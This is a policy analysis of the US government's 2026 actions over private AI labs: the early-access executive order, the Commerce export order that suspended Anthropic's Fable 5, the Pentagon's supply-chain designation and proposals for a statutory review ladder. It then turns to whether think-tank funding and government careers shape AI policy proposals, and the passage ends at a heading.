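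## Government power over private AI companies

In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a licence letter that applied export law to the American company's own product, and the public lost access to the Fable 5 model for almost three weeks. Governments have several other ways to influence what AI labs release while leaving them in private hands, and the US government tried most of them that year.

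### Six instruments

| Instrument | Who triggers it | Legal basis | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary early access | The company, which offers its model | Executive order of June 2026 | None, but the company can decline |
| Required testing | A regulator | None until Congress passes a law | Whatever Congress provides |
| Licensing | A regulator | None for releasing a model at home | Whatever Congress provides |
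| Emergency order | Commerce Department | Export control law, though its reach is disputed | To Commerce itself, or to the courts on narrow grounds |
| Procurement exclusion | Defence secretary | Two supply-chain statutes | A different federal court for each statute |
| Seizure | President | None that plainly fits | The courts, which can also award compensation |

The ranking, from weakest to strongest, is rough. A sweeping emergency order can hurt a company more than a narrow ban on defence contracts.

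Under required testing, a company must let the government examine a model but may then release it whatever the result. Licensing makes it illegal to release a model until an agency approves it. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, wanted something close to licensing. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe his idea as requiring companies to prove a model is safe before releasing it, as the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs.

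A president acting alone probably cannot impose either one. The Civitas Institute, a think tank in Texas, finds no existing legal basis for compulsory vetting. Lawfare, a national security law site, considers three statutes a president might try and quickly dismisses two. The third is the Defense Production Act, whose reach lawyers dispute.

The legal bar for seizing a company is even higher. In 1952 President Truman took over the steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Even with that authority, the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners, which for AI companies could cost the trillions of dollars that Belfield mentions. The US government did not come close to seizing an AI company in 2026, although some writers on the left want it to.

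### Early access

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order works in four steps:

1. Security agencies run a classified test of a model's hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
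3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was a poor hacker would not qualify.

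By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or create any right enforceable in court. The licensing point mattered a great deal to the industry. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. One worry was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

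*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, welcomes the order as "scaffolding" for compulsory testing, because any such regime would need a government test for when a model has become dangerous. So supporters and opponents of licensing both thought the order might lead to it.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, the government went much further. Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon researchers reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the licence letter that led it to disable both models for everyone.

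The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

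Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. It also quotes an anonymous White House official, who told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

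The legal case was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners everywhere.

A model's answer to a foreigner's question also probably doesn't count as an export. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation. However, the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

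Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute allowed the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. An emergency order can therefore have most of its effect before a judge considers whether it is legal.

The models became available again under certain conditions. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. There was no public rule on whether the government would expect the same of other companies.

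### Licensing without a licence

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* attributes the change to a request the White House made in consultation with its science office and the national cyber director's office. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

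A company asked for and received the government's permission to release a product after a wait of only 12 days, but it did so under a system whose founding document rules out compulsory permission.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Commerce's treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other lab. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group well to the center's right, reached the same conclusion about licensing. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The company says it received a request, and it may have had commercial reasons to cooperate.

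Saif Khan, who advised the Biden White House on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. According to PYMNTS, he told Politico that the administration had hired no experts for the work and now had an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. The White House reportedly finished its framework for early access in August but kept it secret. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

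### The supply-chain dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began earlier, over a contract. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to reach an agreement, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

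Shortly before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for firms from hostile countries.

In court the government described a much narrower designation than Hegseth had. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that, under one of the designations, the Justice Department told the judge contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It also said that, under a general licence, they could even use Claude to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. Hegseth's version could have cut Anthropic off from many of its largest customers,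 while the Justice Department's was milder than the June export order.

The Pentagon had used two statutes, and Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains that each has its own route to court. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice:

- **10 U.S.C. 3252.** A federal court in California suspended this designation on 26 March, and Judge Rita Lin ruled it unlawful on 27 August. National security, she wrote, is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports one of her reasons, that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger.
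- **41 U.S.C. 4713.** This challenge went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges there weighed Anthropic's possible losses against "judicial management" of how the military gets AI during a conflict, according to IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*. In May Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth should first have tried something less drastic, such as not buying the product (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

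On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every lab that runs or updates its own models can influence them. The reasoning also gives the Pentagon a way to punish a supplier that limits how the military uses its product, even if a different court considers the punishment retaliatory.

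### The Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September AI chief executives signed a White House accord on safety that Trump calls "morally binding", so it is not law. Days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other leaders:

- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
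- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members, Ruberry reports. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations. The deadline is about 12 February 2027, and the force had not reported by early December. It has asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, as well as "model control and accountability". The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

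Michael will build a system for labs to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. He is an awkward choice because he publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the Pentagon dispute, and a lab might hesitate to report its own mistakes to him. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks voluntary reports have proved insufficient. It wants to make reporting compulsory and give the government power to investigate serious incidents.

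### The NSA's request

In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. AI had become good at finding weaknesses in the mathematics that keeps data private. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

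The two companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses they had reported to the government posed no immediate threat to the public.

Cryptography research is probably the best case for involving a security agency. The NSA knows more about codes than almost anyone, and publishing a serious attack before anyone has a fix could do great harm. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it may want to keep a weakness secret when fixing it would make the public safer. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and labs can make the same discoveries.

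The companies could decline the NSA's request not to publish because it was not an order. An order would have been harder for the government to defend, since the First Amendment protects research papers as speech. Still, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, so labs have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

### Powers between inaction and shutdown

Rasser, a vice president at SCSP, the think tank Schmidt founded, published his proposal in July. He thinks the government lacked two things in June, a trusted body to check Amazon's claim and a legal power to respond in proportion. He wants Congress to create both. A new agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release and could also start a 72-hour emergency review. Its response would depend on what it found:

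| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

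By Anthropic's account, the June problem belonged in the first row of the ladder, but officials who feared cyberattacks would have put it in the third or fourth. The ladder would not have settled that disagreement, so the plan depends on who decides which row applies.

Rasser would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year. To protect the agency from political pressure and industry capture, he wants fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, public findings, competing outside evaluators and money from Congress instead of industry fees.

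Rasser argues that three days is enough to examine a frontier model because the agency would only be checking a specific claim against results from its earlier review. That is plausible for a jailbreak like Amazon's but less so for an ability nobody had thought to test.

The Atlantic Council and Center for American Progress proposals also rely on Congress.

| | Rasser | Atlantic Council | Center for American Progress |
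|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the model | New independent agency | CAISI | Left to Congress |
| Who restricts it | The same agency | Commerce's export control bureau, after a written CAISI finding | The executive branch, temporarily |
| Time limit | Written decision within 30 days | Order expires after 30 days unless renewed with new evidence | None specified |
| Outside check | Courts | Appeals, and evidence sent to Congress within 48 hours | Courts, and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule |

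The 30-day limits would have done little in June, because the shutdown lasted less than three weeks. The written evidence would have mattered more, because it could have shown within days whether Commerce had a case. So would the choice of milder remedies, which could have let Commerce restrict the risky uses without cutting off every customer.

Rasser's compulsory review would also slow releases. He argues that this costs less than sudden shutdowns, partly because the review would overlap with the labs' own testing. Some invented numbers show how much depends on the overlap. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of an 18-day shutdown, and each day without a model already in use costs five times as much as a day's delay before launch. The expected cost of the shutdown is:

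0.1 × 18 × 5 = 9 days of delay

Even if the review prevented all such shutdowns, it would save money only if it added fewer than nine days. A 30-day review would therefore have to overlap with other testing for more than 21 days. This calculation leaves out any harm the review prevents, and preventing harm is its main purpose.

### Who should hold the power

Security agencies can act fast and keep secrets, and their staff are cleared to see intelligence. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting weeks for a court or months for Congress would have been reckless. But in June the government moved quickly because of a phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary. No agency publicly confirmed Amazon's claim, so the episode is poor evidence for the value of official expertise.

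Rasser would borrow specialists from the NSA for his civilian agency to gain their knowledge without giving the NSA the final decision. The Atlantic Council accepts that parts of a test may have to stay classified, but says a company should be able to read the criteria under which it could lose its product.

Events in 2026 show that arbitrary use of these powers is a real danger. The Pentagon called Anthropic a risk to its supply chain while the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with the company. An administration could hide a grudge behind a classified finding, and the courts took nearly six months to reach a final ruling on the first designation. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June order may have been legitimate, but thinks the administration's record of retaliation leaves little reason to trust it.

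It also warns about concentrated power. Under secret rules, a president could let the Republican National Committee have a new model before an election and keep it from the Democrats. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that an administration could use approval to extract concessions, including limits on what models may say. These abuses are hypothetical, as is the scenario Aschenbrenner fears, in which a chief executive controls a private superintelligence. Giving a president sole control over releases would move the danger of concentrated power from the company to the White House.

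That favours a statute with an independent evaluator and quick access to a judge, even if the government has to act somewhat more slowly. Its reach would still be limited. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the government can fully switch off only models that a company hosts itself. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so any test of an open-weight model has to come before release. Chinese models are mostly beyond American jurisdiction, and Rasser warns that each unpredictable shutdown gives customers another reason to switch to them.

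## Whether defence and government funding shapes think tank proposals

Three of the 2026 proposals for controlling AI releases by law came from think tanks with different donors. Eric Schmidt funds SCSP, where Rasser works. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists the Defense Department, the State Department and the embassy of the United Arab Emirates among donors of $1 million or more. The Center for American Progress once received over $500,000 a year from the Emirates, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*. All three nevertheless wanted Congress to decide who may restrict a dangerous model.

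That agreement is evidence against the simplest theory of think tank funding, that each donor buys a policy. But money can also affect research indirectly, without anyone changing a report's text.

### How money could act

| Route | What happens | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of grantee | Donors pay people who already agree with them | Donor lists, and faster growth at think tanks whose views suit donors |
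| Self-censorship | Analysts avoid topics or conclusions that might offend a donor | Almost nothing on paper, so mainly interviews and gaps in the published work |
| Editing | Managers or donors soften, delay or cancel work | Drafts, emails, cancelled events and resignations |
| Hiring | Managers pass over critics | A narrow range of opinion among staff, though rejected applicants rarely learn why |

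Donors can have a large effect on which views get published by choosing whom to fund, even if everyone is honest and no email shows anything improper. Suppose 50 analysts favour a new weapon and 50 oppose it. Donors fund 40 of the supporters and 10 of the opponents, and each funded analyst writes one report. Four-fifths of the reports then favour the weapon, although the analysts are evenly split and nobody has changed their mind.

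Editing and commissioning are easier to document. In 2016 the Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private report on an informal international regime that had hindered their efforts to import drones. The Intercept reported that Michèle Flournoy, then CNAS's chief executive, emailed the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was "what you had in mind". He later praised the finished study. CNAS then published a separate report suggesting that American reluctance to sell drones was driving countries to China, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*. The emails show a donor approving a project in advance, but not whether CNAS would have reached a different conclusion without Emirati money.

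The same ambassador commented on a draft Atlantic Council report about Iran. Its author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument, so a donor who sees a draft does not always have much control over it.

Most cases are more ambiguous. Responsible Statecraft (2021) found that a CNAS paper recommended spending tens of billions of dollars on more B-21 bombers without disclosing that their maker, Northrop Grumman, was one of CNAS's largest donors. Any of the four routes could have produced that recommendation, or an analyst may simply have thought the air force needed more bombers.

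### The 2022 study of nuclear think tanks

In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) looked for these effects in research on nuclear weapons. They wanted to test a claim by the scholars Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka that institutions which support the existing nuclear order get money and influence while those that challenge it do not.

They took the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defence think tanks from a University of Pennsylvania ranking, which gave 53 because the lists overlapped. They dropped Transparency International, because it works mainly on corruption, and seven others that published too little about their funding. Most of the remaining 45 were in Europe and the United States, with some in China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

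Egeland and Pelopidas then searched donor lists and annual reports for companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, and for 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, including every NATO member. They found that 58% of the think tanks took money from the companies, 91% from the governments and 56% from both. Among the ten highest-ranked in each category, the figures were 80%, 90% and 70%.

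They conclude that all 45 had such funding, but their percentages account for only about 42. The other three may be among the nine institutes that belong to, or have formal links with, one of these governments. The definition is also broad enough that a small grant from Denmark's foreign ministry would count the same as a large one from Lockheed Martin, which funded 14 of the 45. The sums varied widely, and many think tanks gave only ranges. CSIS, for example, disclosed receiving between $1.57 million and $3.56 million from 11 nuclear weapons companies in fiscal year 2018.

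Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed 13 people in 2020 and 2021 to find out what effect the funding had. Nine were current or former think tank analysts. The other four had managed grants, two for governments, one for a defence contractor and one for a foundation.

Direct censorship was rare but did happen. One researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Another described a think tank that went bankrupt when its largest donor, a government, withdrew its grants. The interviewee attributed the withdrawal to the think tank's critical work on deterrence. A third recalled a funder getting several people disinvited from an event.

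Self-censorship was much more common. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to it, and one reported avoiding topics because of donors or managers "all the time". The contractor's manager said the company hoped recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests. A former government grant manager said the threat of losing future funding was the main deterrent.

Egeland and Pelopidas think a third effect, which they call perspective filtering, matters most. Donors choose which questions to fund and therefore which groups of researchers prosper. An analyst who supports nuclear deterrence may be sincere, yet might not have been hired with different views. Perspective filtering combines the first and last routes in the table above.

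One interviewee thought that having many donors protected intellectual freedom, while another thought it reduced every argument to a bland consensus. An interviewee with more than 15 years of leadership experience said they had largely kept their integrity and had probably lost donors as a result.

The interviews are good evidence that all three effects exist, but they cannot measure how large the effects are. Egeland and Pelopidas found some of their interviewees through other interviewees, and people who had left a think tank after a dispute may have been more willing to talk. Even if the nine analysts had been a random sample, seven out of nine would be consistent with a true self-censorship rate between about 40% and 97%. An analyst who drops a topic also cannot say what the report would have concluded, or whether a colleague elsewhere wrote it instead.

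Egeland and Pelopidas accept much of this, and say their evidence makes the claim plausible but does not prove it. In a shorter article, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, they add that they rely on the work of many of these think tanks, and that close relations with governments or companies may even help with some research questions. The European Research Council paid for their study. Their programme at Sciences Po in Paris refuses money from both the nuclear weapons business and antinuclear activists.

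### The Quincy Institute's figures

The Quincy Institute has published much more detailed figures for American think tanks. It is a think tank that argues for a more restrained foreign policy, and it chose to count donors it believes benefit from a militarised one. Its researchers say they are trying to expose the dangers of a militarised policy, so they are not neutral about the effects of the money. However, their totals come from think tanks' own disclosures, which anyone can check.

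The study covers 50 influential think tanks, drawn from a published ranking, with foreign institutions replaced by American ones that work on foreign policy. It uses annual reports and donor lists to total the money from foreign governments, the federal government, and the 100 largest defence companies plus nine others, such as Palantir. When a think tank gave only a range, the study counts the lowest figure, so the totals are minimums.

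| Source of money | Total, 2019–2023 | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|
| US government | At least $1.49 billion | RAND, more than $1.4 billion |
| Foreign governments | More than $110 million | Atlantic Council $20.8 million, Brookings $17.1 million, German Marshall Fund $16.1 million |
| Pentagon contractors | More than $34.7 million | Atlantic Council $10.2 million, CNAS $6.6 million, CSIS $4.1 million |

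RAND received about 94% of the federal money because it runs research centres for the government. The other 49 think tanks shared less than $90 million over five years, less than foreign governments gave. Contractors gave even less, about $7 million a year across all 50, while the Council on Foreign Relations alone had revenue of $107 million in 2023. Some of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviews suggest that a small donation can still matter a great deal to the person whose salary depends on it.

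Eighteen of the 50 think tanks disclosed no donors. They include the American Enterprise Institute, whose moderator at a public event once thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

An update in March 2026 extended the tracker to 75 think tanks and added figures for 2024. Foreign governments gave more than $25 million that year. Pentagon contractors gave $7 million, including $2.53 million to the Atlantic Council and $1.42 million to CNAS. Northrop Grumman was the largest contractor donor, with $1.1 million. Thirty of the 75 think tanks disclosed nothing.

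The Quincy Institute's claims about these numbers have become bolder. The original brief says that none of the data "implies any sort of causation", and acknowledges that donors may seek out people who already agree with them. The 2026 announcement, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, suggests that funding "might explain" why so many think tanks backed the American attack on Iran. It does not compare think tanks that took the money with those that did not. The original brief also says that Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed dozens of think tank staff, but they interviewed only nine.

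### Nine of twelve commissioners

The same question applies to official commissions. In 2023 a commission that Congress had created to advise on nuclear strategy issued recommendations that included buying more B-21 bombers. An investigation by the Guardian and Responsible Statecraft found that nine of its 12 members either had direct financial ties to contractors that stood to benefit or worked at think tanks with considerable funding from weapons makers. The commission did not disclose this in its report or at the launch events.

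The nine ties vary widely in strength. The vice chairman registered to lobby for Northrop Grumman in 2017. Two other members worked at the Hudson Institute, which received at least $100,000 from the company but had many other donors. Another member joined a lobbying firm with military clients in September, a month before the report came out, when most of the work was presumably finished. The firm said none of its clients had tried to influence the commission.

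The commission's executive director replied that members of Congress had chosen the commissioners for their experience and that Senate and House ethics rules applied to them. This explains why people with industry ties were on the commission, but it does not rule out that those ties influenced its advice. A better test would have been whether the nine pressed for different recommendations than the other three did, which the investigation did not examine.

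### Who pays for AI policy work

Quincy's tracker leaves out foundations and private donors, which is a serious omission for AI because they fund much of the work. The largest is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which funds research on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, among many other causes.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was founded with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy in January 2019. By 2021 it had funding agreements totalling more than $100 million through 2025, mostly from the same donor. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in its top band, above $10 million. It lists the defence contractor Leidos in a band that ends at $199,999, alongside Scale AI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences.

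Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant differed from those a defence contractor would have. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes national security policymakers as often "overly focused on technological superiority", which could make accidents and arms races worse. The donor also worried that heavy government involvement in AI could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might encourage it by drawing attention to the subject. Yet NSCAI, which cited CSET's research and had CSET's founding director as a member, urged the United States to win the AI race. This would be surprising if CSET's influence simply reflected its donor's views.

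CNAS receives money from both defence contractors and Open Philanthropy, a donor worried about AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy gave it $5,149,398 over three years for work on AI policy and governance, or about $1.7 million a year. It had also given $116,744 in 2020 for Paul Scharre's work there on AI and security. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile from a conservative research group, puts contractors' gifts to CNAS at $6,665,000 between 2019 and 2023, or about $1.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy was therefore giving CNAS more each year for AI alone than the tracked contractors gave for work on all subjects.

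RAND depends far more on the government. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, its revenue was $469.7 million in fiscal year 2025. The Army, the Air Force, the office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies supplied $184.9 million of that, or 39%, and the Department of Homeland Security supplied another 12%. Foundations and other contributors supplied about 19%.

But those proportions do not apply to RAND's work on AGI. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* states that RAND starts and conducts this research itself, using operating income and philanthropic gifts. Some of the operating income probably comes from government contracts, so federal money may still support the work indirectly, although the agencies do not commission it.

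Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $5.5 million to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. It gave another $10.5 million in October 2023, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a further $6 million. These three gifts total $22 million, and there were others. RAND's named donors also include Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded research on AI risk.

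RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend all three gifts at his discretion, which kept the donor, Open Philanthropy, out of individual projects. The gifts are also a clear example of choosing a grantee, since Open Philanthropy had funded CSET when Matheny ran it and said it was impressed by his past work. If it trusted him to choose the topics, it did not need to shape any report.

SCSP relies on the Schmidt family's fortune. It describes itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of the family's Fund for Strategic Innovation. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* list SCSP's chief executive and other senior staff among the fund's highest-paid employees in 2022. The fund had assets of $1.59 billion in 2024, so SCSP does not need the Pentagon's money.

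Schmidt also has commercial interests. The watchdog group Tech Transparency Project notes that he invested in American AI companies while urging the government to spend more on AI, and that he pursued business connections with China's AI industry while warning about it. SCSP declined to comment. Schmidt has backed more than one type of plan. He led NSCAI's call to win the AI competition but later co-wrote the case for MAIM.

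This makes it harder to explain the proposals by defence money alone. Northrop Grumman gains if the air force buys more bombers, but it is less clear what it would gain from chip controls or a threat to sabotage data centres. A donor who fears that AI could cause human extinction has a more direct reason to favour both, because either might slow down a dangerous project. A government-centred plan could therefore reflect the influence of a think tank's defence donors, its AI safety donors or neither. Some think tanks have both kinds of donor, and the Atlantic Council's top donor band for 2025 includes the Defense Department and Coefficient Giving.

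AI safety funding may become harder to separate from the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next $40 billion a year of this funding depends on two stock market listings. Donors whose wealth comes from AI shares would have a financial stake in the companies that their grantees want governments to control.

### The think tanks' replies

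Think tanks generally say that donors do not influence their conclusions. CNAS accepts each gift with a letter stating that it keeps full control over the content. It takes no institutional positions, does not lobby and names nearly all its donors. RAND also says its donors have no influence over findings. Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee that it screens projects for conflicts of interest and discloses who paid for published research. RAND refuses funding from companies, or parts of companies, whose main business is supplying equipment to the Pentagon.

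These rules could stop a donor from rewriting a report, but they do much less about who gets funded. CNAS promises to use money as its donors wish, and tells companies that corporate partners "shape strategic policy conversations". Both statements are consistent with its rule on editorial control, but they leave donors some influence over the agenda.

CSET's long-term funding is a better answer to that problem. Its director said in 2021 that this funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects. One of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees similarly said it was reassuring to have money the main funder could not easily withdraw. Long grants protect researchers between renewals, but CSET would still struggle to replace a donor that provides most of its budget.

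Heritage has stopped taking money from the defence industry. The America First Policy Institute says it takes no money from companies, the government or foreign entities, but it does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

### When nearly everyone takes the money

Even full disclosure would not settle how much funding shapes think tank proposals. If all 45 think tanks in the nuclear study took money from donors with an interest in nuclear deterrence, that fact cannot explain why one wants more warheads and another wants fewer. The money might still have moved all 45 in the same direction, but finding out would require comparing them with think tanks that never took it.

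Egeland and Pelopidas argue that even institutions that refuse such funding work in a debate it has shaped. They may be right, but that would make their theory harder to test, because there would be no unaffected think tanks to compare against.

Contractor money offers more variation. In Quincy's original data, 20 of the 32 think tanks with public donor lists took it and 12 reported none. Suppose that 15 of the 20 favoured some policy, compared with 6 of the 12. That gap of 25 percentage points would look like evidence of influence. But suppose 6 of the 18 secretive think tanks also favoured the policy. The true gap would then depend on donors nobody can see:

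| If the 18 secretive think tanks | Support among those with contractor money | Support among those without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take contractor money | 21 of 38 (55%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 5 points |
| All refuse it | 15 of 20 (75%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 35 points |

The support figures are invented, but the numbers of think tanks come from Quincy. With more than a third of the sample missing, even a careful comparison could be badly wrong. It would also confuse the effects of funding with differences that existed beforehand, since contractors may prefer to fund think tanks that already want a large defence budget.

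The America First Policy Institute says it has no contractor or government funding, yet it too describes AI as a contest to "Beat China". If its account is accurate, this suggests that a think tank can frame AI as a race without such funding, though it is only one case.

Comparing a think tank's proposals before and after its funding changes would be more informative than listing its funders. If Heritage recommends the same weapons as it did before it gave up defence money, the money was probably not changing its recommendations, although it may have helped build the institution. For AI, a researcher could compare what CNAS proposed before and after Open Philanthropy's large grant, or look at how much of each programme's budget comes from one donor. Either comparison would have to account for how much AI itself changed in those years.

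## Whether a career in defence or government shapes judgement

Robert Work ran CNAS, became deputy defence secretary and later served as vice chair of NSCAI. If his experience in these jobs shaped what he wanted the government to do about AI, donor lists would not show it, because they only show who funds an institution.

People who have worked in defence or government may favour government-centred plans for three reasons. Those who already trust the state, or already worry about its rivals, may be more likely to take government jobs. They also learn particular tools and comparisons at work, so someone who has spent ten years on nuclear deterrence may see a deterrence problem in AI. Finally, an analyst who hopes for a post in the next administration has a reason to write what its officials will find acceptable.

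These routes would leave different evidence. Under selection, recruits' views would differ from other graduates' on their first day and change little afterwards. Under training, their views would start out much like other graduates', change during service and stay changed after they leave. Under career reward, the views people sign their names to would differ from those they give anonymously, and the difference should shrink when they retire.

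Defence staff may share a view because their work taught it to them or because people who already held it were more likely to join and stay, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 60 of 100 Pentagon recruits favour government control of AI, and nobody changes their mind in ten years. If 10 of the 60 supporters and 20 of the 40 sceptics leave, supporters make up 50 of the remaining 70, or 71%. A survey would then find more support among long-serving staff than among new recruits, as if the job had persuaded people, when in fact more of the sceptics had left. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, including those who quit, and nobody seems to have done that for views on AI.

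The best evidence on whether career rewards shape judgement is historical. In *Strange Stability* (2026), the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson describes how Cold War experts at universities and think tanks gained power and money by advising the government. They publicly argued for arms control while privately working for weapons makers. Because the book is a history of people who received these rewards, it cannot show how many would have given the same advice without them.

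### Military service and later conflict

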